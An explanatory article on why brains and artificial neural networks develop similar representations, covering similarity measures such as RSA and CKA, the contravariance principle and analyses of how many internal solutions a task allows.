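# How Task and Architecture Constraints Make Brains and Neural Networks Form Similar Representations

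## Representational geometry and how two systems are compared

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among a system's responses to a set of inputs. The system can be a brain area or a layer of an artificial neural network, which is a program built from many simple units whose connection strengths (weights) are learned from examples. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers study this geometry because it lets them compare systems that have no parts in common. Brains and networks that learned separately often arrange the same inputs in similar ways, even when nobody fitted one to the other.

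One explanation for similar representations is that a hard task may rule out most of the arrangements available to a system of limited size and precision, so the systems that solve it end up much alike. The claim that harder tasks leave less varied solutions is known as the contravariance principle. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on how similarity is defined, and researchers have several measures that can disagree badly about the same pair of systems.

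### From an input to a vector

Each unit in a network layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Each unit therefore produces one number for a given image. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is the layer's representation of the image.

For neurons, the numbers are counts of electrical spikes. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) implanted electrode arrays in two macaques. They recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds and averaged the spike counts between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it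 appeared. This turned each image into a vector of 168 numbers and discarded any information in the timing of spikes within that window.

The vectors from two systems cannot simply be subtracted, because they may have different lengths and a network's seventh unit has no natural counterpart among a monkey's neurons. *Representational geometry* explains how to avoid this problem by first comparing inputs with each other within each system. For *n* inputs, this gives an *n* × *n* similarity matrix, whose entries measure how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are. Some researchers use distances instead and call it a dissimilarity matrix. Two matrices for *n* inputs have the same shape whatever systems they came from.

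### An example with three inputs

Suppose that systems A and B each have two units, and that they respond to three pictures as follows.

| Input | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| car | (10, 0) | (6, 8) |

The two systems look unrelated when compared unit by unit. A's second unit responds only to the dog, and B has no such unit. But in both systems, the distance is √10 (about 3.16) from cat to dog, 5 from cat to car, and about 6.71 from dog to car. The distance matrices are identical because B is A rotated by about 53 degrees, which moves each point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

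There is good reason to treat A and B as equivalent, because a later layer that takes weighted sums of these units can undo the rotation in its own weights, so anything it could compute from A it could also compute from B. The same argument covers many changes besides rotations. Suppose a third system, C, is A with the second unit multiplied by ten. The dog moves to (4, 30), and the cat's nearest neighbour is now the car. A later layer could undo that as well, by dividing one weight by ten. The standard measures differ on whether C is the same representation as A.

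### Five measures

In **linear prediction**, the researcher fits each neuron or unit of one system as a weighted sum of the other system's units, then checks the fit on inputs not used for fitting. The fitted weights compensate for any rotation or stretching of the predicting system. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised two objections to ignoring such differences. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map must give the same score to all representations with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. The example above is an extreme case, because two weights and a constant can fit any responses to three pictures. They also argued that the stretching carries information, since networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar directions of large variation. A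 measure that discards scale cannot distinguish a match in those directions from a match in directions with very little variation.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) takes the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of each matrix and correlates the two lists, often by rank. With ranks, any distortion that preserves the order of the distances does not change the score. Rotations do not change it either, provided the underlying distance is Euclidean, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. One common alternative, one minus the correlation between two response patterns, can change under rotation.

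**Centered kernel alignment** (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses inner products in place of distances. Let X and Y hold the two systems' responses, one row per input, with each unit's mean subtracted. Then linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. It stays the same under rotation and under uniform scaling, but stretching one direction changes it.

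To measure the **overlap of nearest neighbours**, the researcher lists the *k* inputs closest to each input in each system, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by *k* and averages over all inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that unrelated systems would score about *k*/*n* by chance, where *n* is the number of inputs, and that with *k* fixed the test gets finer as *n* grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. Ignoring distance may be an advantage. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, argue that keeping two related things together constrains a system tightly, because only one direction leads to a given place while many lead away from it. Large distances could then vary between brains without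 mattering much.

**Single-unit matching** pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. It is stricter about rotations, because rotating the axes changes the result, though reordering the units does not. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended the method to systems of different sizes by letting a unit split its weight among several partners.

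The scores for the toy systems are easy to work out by hand.

| Measure | A and B (rotated) | A and C (one unit stretched) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA, by rank | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Single-unit matching, by correlation | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The measures cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. Single-unit matching is the only one that distinguishes A from B, but this version of it gives A and C a perfect score because correlation is unaffected by how strongly a unit responds overall. A claim about representational alignment (the degree to which two systems' representations match) therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

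The insensitivity of RSA and CKA to rotation also matters in trained networks. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and added to some of them a penalty that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. RSA between the specialised and ordinary networks was 0.961, compared with 0.958 among the ordinary networks, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases. But a measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also performed slightly worse on blurred images, so the difference had some effect on behaviour.

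Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well stricter and more lenient similarity measures separate 35 vision networks grouped into families by architecture and training method. For each measure, they computed the gap between average similarity within families and average similarity between families, in standard deviations. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA and 3.59 for single-unit matching, but only 2.09 for linear prediction. Khosla and Williams had found something similar with brain scans. Networks trained to name objects scored about equally well as models of three different visual pathways under linear prediction, but scored best for the ventral stream under their matching measure, as expected.

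This does not show that stricter mappings are better. Wu and colleagues leave open that linear prediction may separate families poorly because they all share the information it measures. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random seed. They found that single-unit matching predicted one network's units from another's less well than regression did, and was worse at telling layers apart. They propose finding the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one real animal's responses from another's, and using it to evaluate models. This seems a sensible standard, since a model should not have to resemble a monkey more closely than other monkeys do.

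### Three kinds of dimension

The word "dimension" causes similar confusion because it can mean at least three things when applied to a set of representations. A population of 100 neurons that signal which way an animal is facing can illustrate the difference. Neuron *i* has a preferred direction θᵢ. The direction the animal faces is an angle θ, so the population's activity traces a closed loop as the animal turns through a full circle.

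The *embedding dimension* is the number of coordinates each vector has, here 100. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of continuous variables needed to locate the activity on the loop, here one, the angle. The loop is a manifold, a shape that looks flat at a small enough scale.

The *linear dimension* is the number of independent directions the loop spans, and it depends on how the neurons respond. If neuron *i* fires at a baseline rate plus cos(θ − θᵢ), the identity

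cos(θ − θᵢ) = cos θᵢ cos θ + sin θᵢ sin θ

shows that every neuron is a mixture of the same two patterns, cos θ and sin θ. Once the baseline has been subtracted, the loop lies flat in a plane, and its linear dimension is two. Now let each neuron fire only for a narrow range of directions. A narrow bump needs faster waves as well, such as cos 2(θ − θᵢ) and cos 3(θ − θᵢ), and each of these brings two further directions. With ten such waves the loop twists through 20 dimensions. It is still a loop, and one angle still describes it.

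Real recordings look more like the twisted version. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, discuss head-direction cells in the mouse thalamus whose joint activity forms a ring "much like a twisted elastic band". Their terms conflict with those used here, as is common in neuroscience. They call the linear dimension the "embedding dimension" and the number of coordinates the "ambient dimension". With noisy data, the linear dimension also depends on a cut-off, and a common choice is to count the directions needed to account for 80% of the variance.

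### The result from monkey visual cortex

In the experiments that produced the IT cortex recordings described above, Yamins and colleagues showed monkeys 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, in varied positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds. They gave the same images to thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object category from the network's output, and how well a linear regression on the network's units predicted each IT site's responses to new images.

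Networks that were better at recognition were also better at predicting neural responses. The correlation was 0.55 across about 2,000 randomly drawn networks and 0.78 across a similar number that a search procedure had selected for recognition performance, without using neural data. The researchers then built a larger network that matched the recognition performance of the IT sample. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input, which was more than the top layer predicted there.

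Linear prediction is the lenient measure, but the pattern does not depend on it. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compared similarity matrices directly and found that a model's similarity to the brain correlated with its accuracy at separating animate from inanimate things, at 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for monkey IT. The paper cautions that if IT groups pictures by category, any model that does the same will both resemble IT and classify well.

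Yamins and colleagues addressed this worry by testing an imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of every category label. It predicted IT sites better than chance but clearly worse than their network did, so category alone could not explain the match. Architecture alone could not explain it either, since many networks of the same general type predicted IT poorly. They concluded that the task and the architecture "work in concert", but their design could not separate the two much further. In the large comparison, the search for better performance adjusted 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. The filter weights were random draws, so selecting for the task meant selecting an architecture.

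### Inputs, task and architecture

The inputs are an easily overlooked source of similarity between two systems. Almost any system will respond similarly to two pictures that are nearly the same pixel by pixel. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) showed that for this reason even networks with random weights can look alike under CKA, though they compute quite different things.

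Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare the acoustic layout of vowels recorded in fifteen languages with 27 representations of the same recordings. Trained speech and audio models scored 0.90, and untrained networks with matching architectures scored 0.50. Hand-designed spectral features, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. This comparison favours representations close to the input, because the reference layout is itself a property of the sound. The results also depended heavily on the choice of test items. The gap between trained models and spectral features was only 0.0545, but swapping one set of vowel categories for another of the same size changed it by 0.146 on average.

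A *task constraint* is a restriction that follows from what the system has to compute. Researchers study its effect by holding the architecture and inputs fixed and changing the training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* did this with networks trained on many different visual tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 came after the layer that best predicted V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matching the order of these areas in the brain. In an untrained network with the same architecture, one layer best predicted both areas. The same was true after training on certain tasks, including edge detection and solving jigsaws, so the ordering came from training on particular tasks and not from the architecture alone.

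An *architecture constraint* comes from a system's design, meaning its width, depth, wiring and type of unit. To study it, researchers vary the design and keep the task the same. Wu and colleagues grouped 35 networks, all trained on the same image collection, by a score that combined several measures. Among networks trained to predict human labels, convolutional networks and transformers (which let every patch of an image exchange information with every other) fell into separate groups. Networks trained without labels mostly clustered together, whatever their design.

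## The argument that a hard task leaves few solutions

A task specifies a network's outputs but not its internal activity, so it is not obvious why two networks that learn the same task should become alike inside. The contravariance principle offers a reason. Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed it in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to explain why networks trained to recognise objects resemble the primate visual system. Yamins was also first author on the monkey study that had found this resemblance.

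### From harder tasks to similar solutions

In this argument, a task's solution set is all the settings of a given architecture that perform the task to a stated standard. Task A counts as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A's solution set then lies inside B's, so A has no more solutions than B. Cao and Yamins call this a tautology.

They go beyond the definition by arguing that if few systems can perform a task, the ones that succeed probably share the features that make success possible. Any two solutions should then be alike in the ways that matter for the task, even if they differ in others. Their biological example is the fin, which evolved separately in several lineages but is similar in the aspects of its shape that affect swimming. By the same reasoning, because object recognition is hard and primates can do it, a network that does it well should share a good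 deal with the primate visual system.

Cao and Yamins illustrate this by contrasting two tasks. In one, a network tells apart two simple geometric shapes on a plain grey background. In the other, it sorts ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 classes. A network could separate a square from a triangle by detecting corners, measuring area or, if the shapes never moved, checking one well-chosen pixel. Few such shortcuts would work for a thousand kinds of object photographed from many angles.

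Neuroscientists often simplify a task to understand it, but Cao and Yamins recommend starting with the difficult, realistic task, even if the networks perform it less well. A simplified task may have many dissimilar solutions, so a model that fits the data may have little in common with the brain.

Proponents give two reasons, neither conclusive, for thinking that object recognition is hard enough for the argument to apply. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before one worked, and evolution and computer vision reached similar solutions independently.

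Repeated failure shows that working solutions are rare among the approaches people tried, but rare solutions can still differ greatly from one another. The models were also not developed fully independently of neuroscience. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the engineers behind the best models knew little neuroscience but used designs whose originators had drawn on it decades earlier.

### Four evolutionary histories

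Even if a brain and a network perform the same task, the brain may have its particular form for reasons unrelated to that task. Cao and Yamins distinguish four possible histories.

| History | Solutions that were possible | Solutions that evolved | Should a model that solves the task resemble the brain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique | One, reachable by a single evolutionary path | That one | Yes |
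| Convergent | Several paths, all leading to similar solutions | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several different ones | Only one, through historical accident | No |
| Multiple | Several different ones | Several different ones | No |

A biologist who studies only living animals may be unable to tell whether a solution was the only one possible or one of several that could have evolved, because in either case there is only one to observe. Artificial networks can help because researchers can retrain them from different starting points, or change one constraint at a time, and see whether the same solution reappears.

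Convergence would complicate another common use of these models, which is comparing many architectures with brain recordings to find the one that works most like a brain. In *When neural network representations converge*, van Bree (2024) points out that this method needs architectures to differ in the features that make them brain-like. If nearly all trained networks share the most brain-like features, researchers can learn about the task from a good match, but little about which architecture is right.

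### More tasks, larger models and simpler solutions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) adopts the contravariance principle as one of three possible reasons why large AI models might come to represent the world in similar ways.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" calls its version of this argument the **multitask scaling hypothesis**. Fewer representations are adequate for ten tasks than for five of them, so models that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions. Each training example is also a constraint, so more data should have the same effect. The ten tasks exactly meet the definition of "harder", because any model that can do all ten can do the five.

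*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tested this hypothesis by training models on one, two or three tasks and comparing models that had no task in common. Models trained on two or three tasks had substantially more similar representations than those trained on one, with linear CKA levelling off at about 0.85 in the later layers examined. The single-task models were about as accurate on their own tasks, so poor performance does not explain the difference.

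Having fewer solutions cannot fully explain why models trained on different tasks form similar representations. The argument implies that two tasks leave fewer solutions than one, but if one model learns tasks 1 and 2 and another learns tasks 3 and 4, each model's set of possible solutions could shrink without the two sets becoming more similar. The models probably also had to learn some structure in the data that all the tasks depended on.

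The **capacity hypothesis** is that larger models are more likely to converge on the same representation. If one representation is the best possible for a given training objective, two small models may both fall short of it in different ways, while two larger models can both reach it. This assumes that a shared optimum exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites proofs that networks at the global optimum have matching representations under several kinds of training, but the proofs need suitable assumptions about how the data arose.

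This hypothesis is in some tension with the original argument. A larger network can usually do whatever a smaller one can if its extra weights are set to zero, so at any fixed standard of performance it has at least as many solutions. Cao and Yamins therefore suggest using networks that are just large enough for the task. They add that even a simple task may be constraining, and give the example of navigation in fruit flies, which relies on a small, apparently near-optimal circuit. The two positions are compatible if larger models also perform better, because a higher standard can remove more solutions than the extra weights add.

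Huh and colleagues recognise that a model with a billion parameters could fit its data in a needlessly complicated way, and they offer the **simplicity bias hypothesis** to explain why it might not. Training tends to find simple solutions, and they propose that this tendency grows with the size of the model. Deliberate measures such as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, produce some of this tendency, but networks also tend to learn simple solutions without any such penalty.

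They add that specialised systems might not converge, since a system with one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut, especially when energy or computation is scarce. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) disputes the part about energy. It argues from a theorem that convergence depends on the tasks being diverse enough to cover the structure of the data. It also suggests that an energy limit might help by removing activity the tasks do not need. This matters for brains, which have limited energy, but the suggestion is more speculative than the theorem.

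### Which tasks count as harder

Inclusion can rank two tasks by difficulty only when they are nested, such as a demand for 90% accuracy and one for 80%, or a set of tasks and a part of that set. Most pairs of tasks are not nested, and strictly speaking neither are the two in the original illustration. A network can sort photographs into 1,000 classes without being able to tell a square from a triangle, so the definition does not make ImageNet the harder task.

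Even for nested tasks, the harder one may leave just as many solutions. If a network must already name the species in every picture, also requiring it to say whether the picture shows an animal may rule out nothing. Counting solutions is also a problem when weights can vary continuously, because both solution sets are then usually infinite and "fewer" has to mean something like a smaller volume. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge that the informal principle never mathematically defined task difficulty or the size of a solution set, and they define difficulty for their theorems about minimal networks.

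Results that use "hard" in its everyday sense can therefore be misleading tests of the principle. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learned either simple linear features of their inputs or complicated nonlinear ones. In some cases, the networks that had learned complicated features were less similar to each other under RSA than to networks that had learned simple ones, partly because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other. This is a problem for the loose claim that complicated tasks produce similar networks, but it does not contradict the strict claim, because a network that computes the complicated feature need not compute the simple one.

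*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses yet another sense of difficulty, in which hard problems are those that models tend to fail. It found that language models were more alike on these problems than on the ones they solved. But a problem that a model fails has not constrained it to a correct solution, so the principle makes no prediction about this case. Mathematics was an exception, where models were more alike on easy problems (CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The paper attributes this to arithmetic having few correct algorithms, which is contravariance reasoning applied to the problems that models get right.

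Adding tasks to a model's training makes the overall task harder, because the model must solve all of them, but it can also make learning easier. In the multitask study, a model failed to learn a task called "crossing" when trained on it alone, but succeeded when trained on it together with six others.

### Fewer solutions can be further apart

Suppose A is harder than B by the definition. Each setting of the weights produces one representation of a given set of inputs, so the representations that solve A are also among those that solve B. The two most different solutions to A therefore cannot be further apart than the two most different solutions to B. This limit on the largest distance is all that inclusion guarantees about the distances between solutions.

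The average distance between solutions can increase when a task is harder. Suppose that representations are points on a line and that task B has solutions at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The ten distances between pairs add up to 44, for a mean of 4.4. If the harder task A rules out the middle three solutions, only 0 and 10 remain. The greatest distance is still 10, but the mean rises to 10, so two different solutions to A are typically much less alike than two different solutions to B.

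If A had instead left 4, 5 and 6, the mean would have fallen to about 1.3. The argument works only if harder tasks remove solutions in roughly this second way, by eliminating outliers or leaving a single cluster. Cao and Yamins use "dispersion" to mean both the size and the variability of the solution set, but one can rise while the other falls. Their claim that solutions to a hard task are more likely to be similar may well be true of many real tasks, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the tautology.

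### Which solutions training finds

The mean distance between solutions would also be a poor guide to trained networks if training reached some solutions far more often than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that give a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign the answers, and when the researchers drew the weights at random, the probabilities of different assignments varied over about 38 orders of magnitude. Simple assignments were far more likely than complicated ones.

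They then trained networks on 64 of the strings, which leaves 2⁶⁴ ways to answer the rest. A learner that chose among these with equal probability would do no better than guessing. The trained networks did much better when the correct rule was simple, because they already favoured simple rules. But when the researchers greatly increased the spread of the starting weights in one type of network, this preference weakened and performance on simple rules got worse. The preference for simplicity that Huh and colleagues rely on therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the network.

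Networks can end up similar even when a task has many solutions, because training may reach some solutions far more often than others. In the line example, suppose that training on B ends at 5 in 96% of runs and at each of the other four points in 1%. Two independent runs then end only 0.24 apart on average. If A rules out 5 and its runs split evenly between 0 and 10, the average distance is 5, including pairs that end at the same point, so the easier task, B, would produce the more similar networks.

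Adding data seems to narrow the range of typical solutions in at least one respect. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose weights could take only two values. They considered the weight settings that fit all the training examples and estimated how many would reach each level of accuracy on new examples. As the training set grew, these settings clustered more tightly around one level of accuracy. For one network trained on 30 handwritten digits, the most common accuracy among these settings was 28.5%, while gradient descent, the standard way of training a network by small corrections, reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the most common accuracy was 75.0% and gradient descent reached 88.5%.

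The gap between typical and trained solutions shrank in most comparisons, though not all. This gives the contravariance principle some support, because with more examples the solutions varied less and the choice of training method mattered less. But the experiments did not measure representations, which can differ even between networks with the same accuracy.

### History, development and undemanding tasks

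Cao and Yamins describe their principle as a heuristic and list several ways it could fail for brains. Survival may require only adequate performance on a task that is not very constraining. A lineage may also have few genetic resources or a rigid pattern of development, so that it can reach only one of many workable solutions. Every surviving species would then share that solution, which would make it look like the product of a demanding task, but an artificial network without the same limits would not necessarily arrive at it. Brains also face limits on materials and energy that networks do not, and both evolution and training might not find the best solution.

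The effect of history is easier to demonstrate in networks. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting each pair from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both at 97% or better. At that point their average CKA across two layers was about 0.86. Five pairs trained for much longer on the shared examples, but their representations showed no sign of becoming more similar, and their CKA ended at about 0.81.

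The differences in those networks were moderate, and new classifiers could read the digits from either representation almost equally well when they had enough examples. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference between two networks that draw the same skull by computing a colour from each pixel's coordinates. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same architecture but started from new random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

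The two networks produced effectively identical pictures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, while the trained network showed none until its output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the skull in an orderly way, such as opening its mouth, but similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture.

Drawing one picture is a toy task, but it fixes the correct output for every pixel, so no further test on those pixels could have distinguished the networks. The trained network also produced many more distinct internal patterns than the evolved one, which suggests that the architecture had more capacity than the task needed. A smaller network might not have been able to draw the skull in such a disorganised way.

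## Why the same task can be solved with different internal representations

The two skull networks produced the same picture from different internal activity, but a single pair of networks doesn't show how many internal arrangements a task allows. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) answered that question exactly for a simple type of network. They found that the task alone places almost no constraint on the similarity matrix, and they worked out which additional pressures determine it.

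### Changing the hidden layer without changing the output

Their networks have one hidden layer and are linear, so each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. An input x becomes the hidden representation h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The network therefore multiplies its input by W₂W₁. A single layer could compute the same output, but it would have no hidden representation to study.

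Now take any invertible matrix Q, which is one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

which is the same as before for every possible input. The hidden representation, however, is now Qh. If the columns of X are the inputs, the similarity matrix of inner products changes from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X. If Q is a rotation or reflection, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and the similarities stay the same. Other choices of Q stretch or shear the representation, which generally changes them.

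Suppose a network must reproduce its input, and there are two items, with one-hot codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the simplest solution, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix. Let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that Q⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

| | Original network | After applying Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden vector for item 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for item 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
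| Inner product of the two | 0 | 1 |
| Angle between them | 90° | 45° |
| Output for item 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two items are unrelated in the task, but their representations in the second network's hidden layer are fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The new readout weights compensate by subtracting the second hidden unit's activation from the first's.

Any two hidden vectors would work, as long as they do not lie on the same line through the origin, because suitable readout weights exist for every such pair. This poses a problem for the contravariance principle, because reproducing the input is about as demanding as a task on these items can be. A system that can recover the input has everything it needs for any other task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this fact to define representational similarity as a match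 on reconstructing the input, which guarantees a match on every task derived from the input. But both networks in the table reconstruct their inputs perfectly, so such a match does not determine the angles.

### Four classes of solution

Applying Q to one solution does not produce every other solution, because the hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need. Suppose a network learns to sort objects by shape. Colour is an irrelevant direction of the input if it varies among the training examples but never affects the answer, and brightness is an unobserved direction if it never varies in them. The hidden layer can respond to colour with any strength, as long as the readout weights are zero for that response or cancel it out.

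Braun and colleagues derived formulas for the complete set of solutions. The formulas assume nothing about the structure of the training data or the learning method, but they require the hidden layer to have at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers. Braun and colleagues then identified three classes within this set, each made up of the solutions that minimise a particular quantity. Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

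| Class | Quantity minimised | Unique similarity matrix? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | None | No |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | No |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity plus readout weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | Yes |

Least-squares solutions differ from general ones only in that they produce no output for input directions absent from the training data. On the training data, hidden-layer representations can vary just as much in either class. Braun and colleagues call the representations in both classes *task-agnostic* because the similarity matrix depends on which weights the network happens to have. The representations still contain everything the task requires, but their geometry is poor evidence of what the task is.

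The other two classes have *task-specific* representations, meaning that the training data fully determine the similarity matrix. Individual units can still look arbitrary, because any rotation of the hidden layer is allowed. For minimum representation norm, the similarity matrix is the matrix square root of the similarity matrix of the fitted outputs, so the inputs affect it only through those outputs. For minimum weight norm, it also depends on the scale of the inputs. If we double the first input in the example above and keep its target the same, the first item's hidden vector has a squared length of 1 under minimum representation norm and 2 under minimum weight norm. The two classes coincide when the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable.

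Minimizing the representation norm fixes how similar the representations of training inputs are to each other, but it doesn't constrain the weights on directions absent from those inputs. Two networks that both minimize this norm could therefore arrange new kinds of input differently, which matters for experiments.

Braun and colleagues illustrated the classes of solution with 16 items from a hierarchy of categories. A pea, for instance, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs were random vectors, so only the targets contained the hierarchy. In the minimum representation norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden representations, while in the minimum weight norm solution, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and accidental similarities among the inputs. They also found a general solution whose hidden activity formed a picture of an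 elephant when laid out as a grid of units and items.

### Which pressures fix the representation

Good performance on further data does not guarantee a task-specific representation. Braun and colleagues took all the solutions to one dataset and derived the ones with the lowest error on a second. The second dataset constrained the product W₂W₁ in directions that the first had left unobserved, but it did not constrain how that product is split between the two layers, so the best solutions could still be task-agnostic.

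Robustness to input noise fails to determine the representation for the same reason. Independent noise of variance σ² in each input coordinate adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error. Least-squares solutions minimise this, but their similarity matrices can still vary freely. Any pressure that depends only on what the network computes leaves Q undetermined, because Q cancels out of the product.

With noise in the weights, by contrast, the readout weights W₂ amplify disturbances in W₁, and the hidden activity W₁X amplifies disturbances in W₂. When the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected error increases with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Minimum representation norm solutions minimise this sum, so they alone are the most robust to noise in the weights.

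In the example with two items, the original network's squared hidden activities sum to 2 and its squared readout weights sum to 2, for a total of 4. After Q is applied, the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have squared lengths of 1 and 2, and the readout matrix has three entries of size 1, so the total is 3 + 3 = 6. Adding a little independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected error (half the mean squared error) by about 2σ² in the original network and 3σ² in the altered one.

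No other Q can bring the sum of the activity and weight terms below 4. If Q stretches some direction by a factor *s*, that direction adds *s*² to the activity term and 1/*s*² to the weight term. These add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *s* = 1. The Qs that minimize the sum are therefore rotations and reflections, all of which keep the two items at right angles.

### The elephants in a nonlinear network

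Nobody has fully described the set of solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues relied on demonstrations. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its 1,024 hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero. After ordinary training from small starting weights, the similarity matrix reflected the digit classes.

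They then altered the trained network's weights so that its hidden activity on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring its predicted class to stay the same for every image in the training set. This requirement was fairly loose, because the network's exact outputs could change as long as the same class ranked highest, and it did not cover predictions on new images.

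Requiring two models to give the same probabilities, not just solve the same task, does not necessarily constrain their representations much more. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes standard classifiers and many language models. These models compute a vector for the input and a vector for each possible answer, and give higher probability to answers whose vectors point the same way as the input's. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, which is the same freedom as Q.

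If the probabilities are only nearly equal, the representations can differ much more. One model might arrange cats, dogs, cars and trucks in four clusters around a circle, in that order, while another swaps the dogs and the cars. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because cats and cars are opposite each other in the first and neighbours in the second. But lengthening both models' answer vectors brings the probability of the right answer closer to 1, so the difference between their outputs can be as small as we like. Nielsen and colleagues also found classifiers of small photographs that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason. In their synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations.

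Braun and colleagues also tested changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly. The first multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number. The second added nuisance units with random incoming weights and no effect on the output, and the third duplicated a unit and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. The theorems about minimal networks exclude such redundant units. A fourth change added weights on input directions absent from the training images, such as pixels that are always black, and preserved the outputs only for inputs like those images.

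They applied these changes to networks trained from eight starting points. As in the linear theory, none of the changes increased test error when there was almost no noise. Only the added weights on unused input directions made the networks more sensitive to input noise. Parameter noise did more harm to networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicate units than to the originals, though the harm was smaller with duplicate units because the noise partly averaged out.

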